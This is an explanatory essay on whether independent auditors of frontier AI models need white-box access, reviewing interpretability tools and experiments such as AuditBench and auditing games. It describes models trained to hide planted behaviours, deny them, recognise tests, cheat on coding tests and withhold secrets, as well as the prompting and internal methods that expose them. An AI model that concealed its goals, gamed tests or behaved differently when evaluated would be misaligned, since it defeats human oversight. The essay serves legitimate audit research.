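# Whether White-Box Access to AI Models Is Worth Its Cost While Interpretability Tools Are Immature

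## White-box access and the dispute over its value

In an outside audit of an AI model, people who do not work for the company that built it test the model, read whatever the company lets them read, and report on whether the company's safety claims hold up. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want audits of the most capable ("frontier") models to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, for instance in a cyberattack; unintended behaviour; theft of the model or of users' data; and wider social harm such as addiction. For each risk, auditors would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

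Companies also test their own models, but much of the evidence is confidential, and a company has a reason to judge its own work favorably. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so the company shows it to outside evaluators and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

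Independent organisations do much of the work. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Apollo Research specialises in detecting deception by AI systems. Governments also have their own institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and, in the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. Government auditors have independence problems too. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

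METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) illustrates what an audit can establish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information, and METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents work without the company's permission, but could not make them highly robust. Such an audit produces a reasoned judgement about risk, and the quality of that judgement depends on what the auditors could see.

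### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network, the kind of program behind current language models, turns numbers into other numbers, mostly by multiplying and adding. For example, a toy spam filter might count the links and exclamation marks in an email. It multiplies the number of links by 2 and the number of exclamation marks by 0.5, then adds the results to get an intermediate number. It multiplies that number by 3, subtracts 20, and flags the email as spam if the score is above zero. An email with three links and four exclamation marks has an intermediate number of 8 and a score of 4, so the filter flags it.

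The **weights** of this filter are 2, 0.5, 3 and −20. Training set them, and they stay the same for every email. The 8 is an **activation**, a number that the filter computes anew for each email and that exists only while the filter processes that email. A **gradient** is the rate at which the output changes as one of the other numbers changes. Here each extra link adds 6 to the score and each extra exclamation mark adds 1.5.

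Suppose an auditor wants to know how a spammer could get past the filter. With **black-box access**, she can only send emails and read the verdicts, so she has to edit, resend and guess. With **white-box access**, she can read the weights, activations and gradients, and usually change them. From the gradients she can immediately see that deleting one link lowers the score from 4 to −2, and that a spammer who kept the links would have to delete three exclamation marks to get past the filter.

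A large language model does the same kind of arithmetic with billions of weights, arranged in layers, and each layer produces thousands of activations for every fragment of text. Nobody designed these numbers to have specific meanings. The toy filter's intermediate number plainly measures something like pushiness, but a single activation in a language model may play a part in many unrelated things, and its meaning is usually obscure. An auditor with white-box access can therefore read every number in the model and still not know why it acts as it does. **Interpretability** is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from these numbers, and sceptics of white-box access point to its immaturity.

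Contracts and policy papers refer to several forms of access between black-box and white-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define *grey-box* access as access to some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or a portion of its activations. Their *de facto white-box* access lets auditors run any computation on the internals through an interface, but not copy the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a conference paper, proposes a similar arrangement, in which special hardware passes on analytical signals and keeps the weights hidden. *Outside-the-box* access, also Casper and colleagues' term, covers the material around the model (training data, code, documentation, the company's own test results), and an auditor can have extensive access of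 this kind without seeing any activations. A model's "chain of thought", the text in which it reasons before it answers, is an output, so reading it counts as black-box access, though companies do not always show it to auditors.

Regulators have not settled which of these forms of access an auditor should get. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, each combining access to the model with information about it. It matches black-box access to what the Code calls "best practice", grey-box access to "the state of the art", and white-box access to "more innovative" processes. On this reading, a company could satisfy the Code without giving evaluators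 white-box access.

### The internal tools

Any method that reads or alters activations, weights or gradients is an internal tool. Five of them matter most to the dispute.

A **probe** is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to detect one property, such as whether a reply is a lie. The auditor collects examples with known answers, records the activations for each, fits the probe to some of them and tests it on the rest. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, build lie detectors for four language models this way. Because each probe is fitted to one chosen property, it cannot detect anything the auditor did not think to look for.

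Researchers can use a **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) without having a particular suspicion about the model. An SAE is a second network that splits the model's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active on any one text. A person or another model then labels a feature based on the texts that activate it, and the label can be wrong.

A **steering vector** is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour in a particular way. Anthropic, for instance, has suppressed internal representations linked to recognising tests, so that a model being tested would behave more as it does in ordinary use.

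An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It is convenient because the auditor can ask questions and get answers in plain language, but the answers come from a language model and may be wrong.

A **natural language autoencoder** (NLA) is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into text and one that tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. A good reconstruction is evidence that the text carries information about the activation, but it does not establish that a human reader will interpret the text correctly.

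### Where the demand came from

The current demand for white-box audits dates from a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, who came from universities, think tanks and Apollo Research. At the time, every publicly known outside audit of a leading model had been black-box. They objected that a model accepts far too many possible inputs to test them all, so a black-box audit's result depends on which inputs the auditor thinks to try. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the answers without fixing the flaw. And a model's own explanations of its behaviour are a poor guide, because they tend not to match the reasoning that produced the answer. The paper contrasts these limits with three uses of white-box access.

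The most direct use of white-box access is to find stronger attacks. An attack is an input built to make a model fail, and auditors use attacks to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour. Gradients show which changes to the input bring failure closer, as in the spam filter example. This is harder with text than with images, because a word can't be changed by one per cent, but researchers have found ways around the problem. They found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running gradient methods on openly available models and then trying the results on the closed ones. This slightly supports the sceptics too, because it means an auditor can get part of the benefit without white-box access to the target. Auditors with full access can also attack the activations directly, which may expose hidden triggers that no ordinary input would find, although the evidence that this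 predicts resistance to ordinary attacks came mainly from image models.

*Interpretability* is the most ambitious of the three. Black-box tests can show that a failure exists by producing it, but no finite number of them can show that it doesn't. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had said they were conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against pandering than any number of replies that showed none. This reasoning is sound but limited, because a classifier can also fail because it is a bad classifier, and a model that does represent a user's politics may not act on them. Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect and the thorough analysis of large models an open challenge.

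*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Developers use it to suppress harmful abilities, but other researchers had found that a small number of harmful examples could bring those abilities back, so an auditor who can fine-tune the model can check which ones remain after safety training. This matters most if someone steals the weights, or if the company publishes them or sells fine-tuning to customers. Fine-tuning and gradient attacks don't require an explanation of what goes on inside the model, so the immaturity of interpretability tools affects only one of the three uses.

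Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors should disclose what access they had, since nobody can interpret the results otherwise, and that white-box and outside-the-box access allow "substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone". Their paper surveys techniques and predates most of the evidence that now bears on the question, including the experiments in which teams with and without internal access searched for a flaw that researchers had planted, and the use of internal tools on frontier models.

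Practice changed slowly after that. The UK institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that Anthropic's outside evaluators worked through an ordinary programming interface. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier companies committed in September 2026 to "employee-like" access for outside evaluators. Anthropic has since begun to give a METR team this access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of what the company's chief executive had promised.

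Employee-like access can consist largely of documents, logs, saved versions of the model and conversations with staff, so it is not the same as white-box access. Of OpenAI's four assessors, only Goodfire, an interpretability company, has the announced task of analysing model internals, and its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Deep access also does not guarantee that the public learns much. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

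### The two positions

Sceptics hold that an audit should concern what a system does, which black-box tests measure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on evidence in auditing, notes that these tests work on any model whatever its design, carry fewer risks than deeper access, and produce results that reflect how the system would behave in practice. It concludes that black-box access is the necessary minimum but leaves open when an auditor needs more. Sceptics add that regulators would not know how much weight to give an uncertain reading of activations. Effort spent on winning access might also do more good elsewhere, since Goyal and colleagues found that deeper access can bring diminishing returns and that more queries or computing power can sometimes replace it. Companies have their own reasons for agreeing with the sceptics, chiefly trade secrets and privacy.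 On this view, the demand for white-box access is premature, and regulators should return to it once interpretability tools have proved reliable.

Supporters reply that a model's behaviour in tests is becoming a worse guide to its behaviour in use. Their main worry is **evaluation awareness**, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better than it otherwise would. Asking the model whether it is being tested does not settle the matter because, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, the question itself hints at a test. Reading its chain of thought reveals only what it writes down. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with the auditing group AVERI, proposes giving outside evaluators access to activations, fine-tuning and any steering tools the company uses in its own tests. Apollo Research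 also maintains that training suppresses signals in activations less easily than signals in text, but it cites no experiment for this, and as an evaluator it has a stake in the outcome. Supporters concede that the tools are imperfect but argue that work on secure arrangements has to begin before the tools are ready, because those arrangements take time to build.

Anyone who demands, grants or funds white-box access first needs to establish what the tools add to a good behavioural audit, since beating a careless one proves little. They then need to weigh that benefit against the risk of leaks, the staff time required and the bargaining power given up, and consider whether a less burdensome form of access would provide most of it. Only then does it make sense to ask whether to wait, which depends on how fast the tools are improving and how long it would take to arrange access once they had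 improved.

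## Setting the comparison: what internal tools add to a good behavioural audit

The more careful sceptics of white-box access accept that internal tools sometimes find things, but ask whether a competent auditor without those tools would have found them anyway.

### The sceptical argument

If an audit should concern what a model does, reading the model's activations is worthwhile only if it helps the auditor better judge how the model will act. Suppose an SAE feature labelled "deception" activates during a test. A regulator learns little from this until someone has shown that models in which the feature activates deceive more often than models in which it doesn't.

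Internal tools also make serious errors. The methods that try to untangle a model's activations leave part of its activity unexplained. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so nobody knows how much these methods miss. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial case where those features were known. SAEs may do better on real models, but there is no direct way to check.

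The sceptic also doubts that white-box access can provide assurance, the benefit its supporters hope for most. Finding no deception in a model's internals proves as little as finding none in its replies, since the auditor may have looked in the wrong place in either case. A sufficiently capable model might also come to represent its plans in a form that the tools cannot decode. On this view, auditors cannot certify a very powerful model as safe with either approach, so it is unfair to hold behavioural testing to a standard that interpretability also fails to meet.

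Meanwhile, behavioural methods keep improving. A second model can read the first one's chain of thought for signs of bad intent. Auditors can question many copies of a model separately and look for inconsistencies, or set up situations that tempt it to misbehave. They can also edit the model's reasoning so that it appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it. None of this requires access to activations, so a regulator that uses its bargaining power to get white-box access may be giving up a lot for one more unreliable tool.

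Some of the people who hold this view built the tools. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025) that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, which still seemed far out of reach. It now prefers methods that it can test on practical tasks. The team still sees a use for internal tools, and its leading example of a success is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which partly corrected for the model's ability to recognise tests.

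An unreliable tool can still improve an audit if it catches dangerous models that the other tests miss. Suppose, for illustration, that behavioural tests catch 80 of every 100 dangerous models and an internal tool catches only 40. If the tool's failures are independent of the tests' failures, it will catch 8 of the 20 models that the tests miss, raising the total to 88. If it detects only models that also misbehave openly, it will catch none of the 20. The tool's success rate is 40% in both cases, so that rate alone isn't enough to decide whether to buy it. False alarms also matter, since someone has to investigate each one.

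### When sparse autoencoders met simple probes

The sceptics' best-known evidence concerns SAEs, which took up much of the field's effort in 2024. Researchers hoped that a classifier built from only the few SAE features relevant to a question would ignore accidental patterns in its training examples. It would then handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, which uses all the activations.

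Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Nanda's team, tested this hope in 2025 on the practical problem of detecting users who want help with something harmful. Some of the requests came inside "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The researchers trained classifiers on one set of requests and jailbreaks and tested them on another. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar set. A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not fit its own training examples. Classifiers with about twenty features could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, and further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probes. Partly because of this result, the team cut back its basic research on SAEs.

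Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) classifiers with standard methods on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They imagined a practitioner who tries five standard methods and keeps whichever does best on a validation set. Adding SAE classifiers to the options made the final choice slightly worse on fresh data. SAEs also brought no overall advantage with scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled data, which the researchers had chosen to test because they expected SAEs to help there. One feature that recognised the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English did not respond to it at all in French.

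Their work also shows how a weak baseline can make a new tool look better than it is. When the SAE classifiers could use a whole text but the ordinary probes only its last fragment, the SAEs won on 19.6% of the datasets. Once the ordinary probes could use the whole text too, the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a recurring pattern in which promising results disappeared whenever the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline, although they "really wanted SAEs to win".

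*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) later found the same ranking in monitors that predict an AI agent's decisions about using software tools. On two open models, probes on raw activations beat probes on SAE features by every measure. The researchers still kept the SAE version in their main system because a reviewer can inspect its features, which matters in a field like finance where somebody has to explain why an alarm went off.

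These results weaken the case for SAEs much more than the case for white-box access. The probes that outperformed SAEs also read activations, so an auditor who could see only outputs could have used neither tool. Smith and colleagues thought companies could already use probes to monitor for unsafe behaviour, since they take little compute to run. They also found SAEs helpful for exploring data. For example, they used SAE features to discover that a probe could rely on a spurious cue, because one group of prompts tended to end in brackets. Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries with simpler methods, though these may take longer if nobody knows what to look for.

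In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) disputes the claim that large models are beyond understanding. He argues that a neural network is a closed, deterministic system designed by people, so it should be easier to understand than a living thing, and biologists are not discouraged. He also lists cases where analysis improved AI, which some sceptics say has never happened. In 2013, researchers used a new way of tracing an image classifier's decisions to build a better classifier. The discovery of "induction heads", components that help a language model continue a repeated pattern, led to improvements in a different type of network.

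Potts conceded in August 2025 that he could not name a clear success for interpretability in safety. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. As far as the public knows, internal tools played no part. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would rely in the near term on a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing, and invest in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail. That is a good reason to fund research, but it gave regulators little reason at the time to expect better audits from internal access. Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5 came later that year.

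### Uplift, and why the baseline decides it

Both sides are really arguing about one quantity. The **uplift** of an internal tool is the success rate of the best audit that includes it, minus the success rate of the best audit that does not, with equal effort spent on both. If B is the best behavioural audit and T is the tool:

uplift = success(B + T) − success(B)

Researchers can get this wrong in several ways. They may compare T with a careless B, or spend weeks refining T and only an afternoon on B. They may also measure T alone against B alone. That comparison shows which one an auditor should choose if they can have only one, but not what they would gain from having both.

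Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed an experiment to study the careless baseline. They call the problem the "elicitation confounder", in which an internal tool seems to uncover something hidden that a better question would have brought out. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a particular car. Each model followed its own hidden rule, which used one to four of the ten facts it was given. Some models also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An auditing agent then saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others, sometimes with the output of one extra tool.

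With the truthful models, the agent predicted 73.0% of decisions correctly from the ten examples alone. The best internal tool, a gradient-based method that traces which facts influenced the answer, raised this to 79.4%. When the researchers instead made the model continue the phrase "yes, because" or "no, because", the agent reached 81.8%. The internal tool therefore beat the ten examples alone by 6.4 points but fell 2.4 points short of asking the model for its reasons. With the models that had learned false explanations, asking for reasons lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.1%, while the gradient method raised it to 78.7%. SAEs gave no reliable gain in any of the three conditions.

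So internal tools helped most where the model's own explanation was missing or false, the situation that worries supporters of white-box access. Even there the gain was under five points, on small models with simple rules. The gain was larger when the agent had less evidence. With three decisions instead of ten, the gradient method led the examples alone by about ten points where explanations were missing or false.

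Zhong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on uplift for an ideal auditor, one who makes the best possible use of everything available:

0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output carries about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already knows from the new case, the earlier decisions and the model's explanation. One bit is about 0.69 nats. If the tool adds 0.02 nats, the uplift is at most √0.01, or ten percentage points. If the tool only repeats what the auditor already knows, I and the uplift are both zero, however striking the output looks.

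For an ideal auditor, the value of another tool is never below zero, because she can ignore it. When a real auditor does worse with a tool than without it, the tool has distracted or misled her, and the loss may disappear if she learns to use it better.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared internal and behavioural tools on harder targets. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One model always flatters the user, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers.

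They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from transcripts in which an assistant displayed the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 synthetic documents, such as reports of fictional evaluations, that described a model with the behaviour. Many models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. In the lighter version of this training, they took conversations in which a model had confessed, removed the confessions from its replies, and trained the model on the edited conversations. The stronger version, which uses a method called KTO, also included the original confessions as examples of what not to say. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two versions of the training against confession produced 56 models.

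The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. An audit counted as a success if another model judged any of the guesses correct. The researchers ran 16 audits per audited model with each of 13 tool configurations, so each configuration's overall score is based on 896 audits.

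In the default configuration the agent could only chat with the target and set its system prompt. Each of the other twelve added one tool to this:

- Five configurations used internal tools. Two were steering vectors, one meant to make the model more honest and one to make it more likely to confess. The others were SAEs, an activation oracle, and the "logit lens", which shows what word the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer.
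- Three used unusual ways of prompting. In *prefilling*, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply and the model has to carry on from there. In *user-turn sampling*, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In *text completion*, the model continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation.
- Three were "scaffolded" versions of those prompting methods. A helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and hands the agent the results.
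- One supplied transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through many test scenarios.

The scaffolded tools won easily. Here are some of the overall success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report:

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default) | 35.5% | Messages and system prompts |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% | Messages and system prompts |
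| Prefilling, user-turn sampling or text completion, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% | Control over how the input is formatted |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | Control over how the input is formatted |
| Scaffolded user-turn sampling | 53.2% | Control over how the input is formatted |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | Control over how the input is formatted |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | Activations, to read and change |

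The internal tools' results depended heavily on the target. The easiest models to audit had learned from documents and received the lighter training against confession. The default agent succeeded in 40.2% of runs on these models, and the five internal tools averaged 46.9%. The internal tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from transcripts. On KTO-trained models, they did worse than the default agent, by an average of 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 points for transcript-trained ones.

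On easy targets, internal tools beat ordinary chat by 6.7 points. But scaffolded text completion found the planted behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the same models, almost 40 points more than the average internal tool. On the hardest models, which were trained on transcripts and then with KTO, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

For example, one model expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. The default agent identified this behaviour in 1 run out of 16. With SAEs it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. SAEs are therefore a large improvement over the default agent, but they can add at most one successful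 run in 16 if the auditor already has either scaffolded tool.

Scaffolded prompting also worked on the model that praises Anthropic researchers, where none of the internal tools helped. When the scaffolded tool had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one.

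### What AuditBench did not compare

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent one extra tool at a time, so no agent had both scaffolded prompting and an activation oracle. The experiment therefore shows that scaffolded prompting is the better choice if an auditor can add only one tool. It does not measure uplift as defined above, because it did not test the best behavioural audit with an internal tool added. There was little room for improvement on the easiest models, and although there was plenty on the hardest, there was no sign that the internal tools could improve results on those models.

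The amount of testing was not quite equal either. The agent's limit of 25,000 tokens did not count tool output, and one call to a scaffolded tool could return 100 samples from prompts the agent did not have to write. Part of the scaffolded tools' lead over ordinary chat comes from this extra testing. They are still a fair baseline for a real audit, since any auditor can pay a model to write prompts.

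The design of the internal tools, by contrast, put them at a disadvantage. An agent could give the scaffolded tools a hint about what to look for, but the SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools accepted no instructions and always returned readings from the same 50 general prompts. An agent that suspected a bias about AI regulation could not run the SAE on a conversation about that topic. Auditors with real white-box access could, and they might do better as a result.

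### Why agents waste good evidence

Before running the full audits, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check did not improve the audits. The researchers call this the **tool-to-agent gap** and attribute it to three causes.

Agents often fail to use a tool, or use it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. On the document-trained models, the agent found only about 15% of the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. Agents with prefilling often started the target's response with words it would probably have said anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling.

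Noisy tools distract agents from better ideas. Models under honesty steering often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the agents followed up on these confessions. Agents that read the Petri summaries sent the target about a third as many test messages as default agents did. Half of these agents used their messages to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. On the easiest models, Petri lowered the agent's performance by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

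Finally, it is easier to recognise evidence for a known answer than to work out the answer from the evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue for anyone who already knows about the cheating. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. They made the same kind of mistake with behavioural evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agents took this for sycophancy.

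The gap therefore affects prompting tools as well as internal ones. Scaffolding closed much of it for prompting, and someone may yet do the same for internal tools. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think so. Honesty steering, the worst of the tools in the table above, pushed the activations by the same amount at every token. Herbster and colleagues built versions that intervene only where the activations look dishonest, and report that these doubled the rate at which hidden behaviours were found on AuditBench. A null result from one team is weaker evidence than it looks, because a poor score can reflect a poor version of a tool.

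### "Black-box" tools that need special access

The prompting tools that performed best on AuditBench count as black-box, but they require more control than an ordinary chat window gives. When someone chats with a model, software wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking. To prefill a response, an auditor has to write inside the model's turn. To sample the user's turn, she has to open it with the right marker and let the model continue. For text completion, she has to remove the markers. Sheshadri and colleagues describe only their default configuration, with messages and system prompts, as similar to what most commercial interfaces offer.

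An auditor should therefore not assume that a company's public interface allows any of these methods, and an access agreement ought to list each of them by name. A company has some reason to withhold them from the public, since prefilling can draw out replies that a model would otherwise refuse. That reason is much weaker for a vetted auditor, and none of the three methods exposes weights or activations. Judging by the AuditBench results, an auditor who has only ordinary chat would gain more from these methods, with a helper model to write the prompts, than from any of the five internal tools.

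### How far the results carry

Each AuditBench model acquired its behaviour through fine-tuning on one narrow subject. Such training can leave obvious traces in a model's activations, which would make the internal tools look more effective than they would be against a flaw that emerged gradually from ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no uplift from three activation-reading tools on behaviours that nobody had planted.

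Planting behaviours through training probably also makes the best prompting tools look more effective than they are. Scaffolded text completion did best on models that had learned from documents, and those models had been trained to continue documents. Likewise, the model that invented Anthropic employees was reproducing a kind of user that appeared in its training. If a frontier model has a dangerous tendency that it didn't learn from a set of documents or transcripts, these methods may reveal much less.

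Planting can also damage the model, which makes internal tools look worse than they are. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a gentler method. The originals had lost some of their general conversational ability, and their reasoning no longer resembled that of the model they came from. Retraining largely repaired this damage, and the logit lens then improved most on the models whose abilities had recovered most. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, a mistake in the training data made many KTO-trained models write the user's next message after their own reply. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Three of the corrected models kept about 95% of the original model's ability to follow instructions.

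The researchers also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and all 12 had received the lighter training against confession. One of them was the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, which is the strongest example in favour of SAEs, so the tools had an advantage there. Their weakness on KTO-trained models may be partly because the researchers didn't tune them on any such models.

None of the 13 configurations lets the agent fine-tune the target, which deeper access would allow. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained a small, random portion of a model's adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour, expecting a model that already had the behaviour to learn it faster. This separated seven smaller AuditBench models from the unmodified original. It also worked on five models of their own,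 where ten prompting attacks, including prefilling, could not tell the models with a hidden behaviour from those without. However, the auditor has to suspect roughly the right behaviour in advance, and Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with a realistic behavioural audit, so its uplift is unknown.

The main AuditBench results come from one base model and one small investigator, Haiku. A stronger agent might make better use of a noisy SAE reading, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the tool-to-agent gap to narrow as agents improve. But a stronger agent might also write better prompts without any help, which would raise the baseline. A practical advantage of agents is that researchers can run them thousands of times on the same model, whereas a human team cannot repeat an audit once it has learned the secret. Human teams have still played a few such auditing games, with more skill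 and time than Haiku had.

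## Finding planted behaviours: the auditing games and what decided them

Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game with human teams in 2025. Companies often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its replies in place of a human judge. Marks and colleagues gave a language model the objective of pleasing reward models, whether or not its replies helped the user, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted.

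Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds that SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, and that auditors identified the objective by inspecting the features that activated. Supporters of white-box access can fairly cite this as a case where people read a model's internals and found something it had learned to hide.

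In the same work, Marks and colleagues introduced one prompting method, user-turn sampling, and used another, text completion. Scaffolded versions of both later beat every internal tool on AuditBench. The game therefore shows that a team with SAEs can succeed, but not that a team with good prompting methods and no SAEs would have failed.

### Weights or training data

The three teams that succeeded had the model's training data as well as its weights, and the team that failed had less access, so the result can't be credited to the weights alone. Casper and colleagues classify training data as outside-the-box access.

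Sheshadri and colleagues took from this game the idea of planting a behaviour through training documents that describe the behaviour. An auditor who can search such documents may find the answer in plain English, without any skill in interpretability. A frontier company's training data probably contains no explicit description of a flaw that nobody intended, although it might contain the examples that caused the flaw. Access to training data could therefore be more useful in a game than in a real audit.

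To separate the effects of the weights and the data, researchers would need teams with both, teams with only the weights, teams with only the data, and teams with neither. They would need several of each, because teams differ in skill and luck. If access made no difference and one team out of four was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. An auditor negotiating with a company should therefore ask for both the weights and the data, since the game does not show which one mattered.

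Replaying the game cannot settle this, because the players now know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), about a later game with a single team of auditors, acknowledges that, for the same reason, blind games cannot yield a detection rate. AI agents can replay a game without knowing the answer. One agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel, and it uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

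### Three models with a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared internal tools with prompting methods on models they had trained to keep a secret. Their auditor did not have the training data, so it could not have won that way. They used three kinds of secret:

- **A word.** The model plays a guessing game. It gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never says the word.
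- **An encoded instruction.** Each prompt contains an ordinary question and an instruction written in Base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The model follows the instruction, for instance to reply in Polish, but will not reveal what it says.
- **The user's gender.** One version of the model learned to treat every user as a woman, and another to treat every user as a man. The model's advice reflects this, but it denies knowing the user's gender.

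The auditor was a small language model, deliberately weaker than the model it was investigating. In each trial it saw one exchange with that model, usually with the output of one extra method, and tried to guess the secret. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word and one at the gender, so random guessing would get the gender right half the time. It had five guesses at the instruction, and GPT-4 scored the closest one out of 100 for similarity to the real one.

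Some exchanges began with an ordinary request, such as for a hint, and others with a direct demand for the secret. The table gives the scores Cywiński and colleagues report.

| Secret | Type of question | Exchange only | Best internal tool | Best prompting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Ordinary | 42.1 | 85.1 | not tested |
| Word | Direct demand | 1.1 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| Encoded instruction | Ordinary | 23.7 | 48.8 | not tested |
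| Encoded instruction | Direct demand | 13.4 | 52.2 | 96.8 |
| User's gender | Ordinary | 51.8 | 85.4 | not tested |
| User's gender | Direct demand | 50.5 | 87.0 | 97.7 |

After direct demands for the secret, user-turn sampling was the best method for all three. The researchers had the model refuse, opened the user's next turn with words such as "Yes, my gender is:", and let the model finish the sentence. The model had learned to withhold the secret in the assistant's turns, but this training did not carry over to the user's turns. Prefilling the assistant's reply worked almost as well for the instruction and the gender. No method worked well for the word, because training had strongly suppressed it in English, though asking for it in another language helped.

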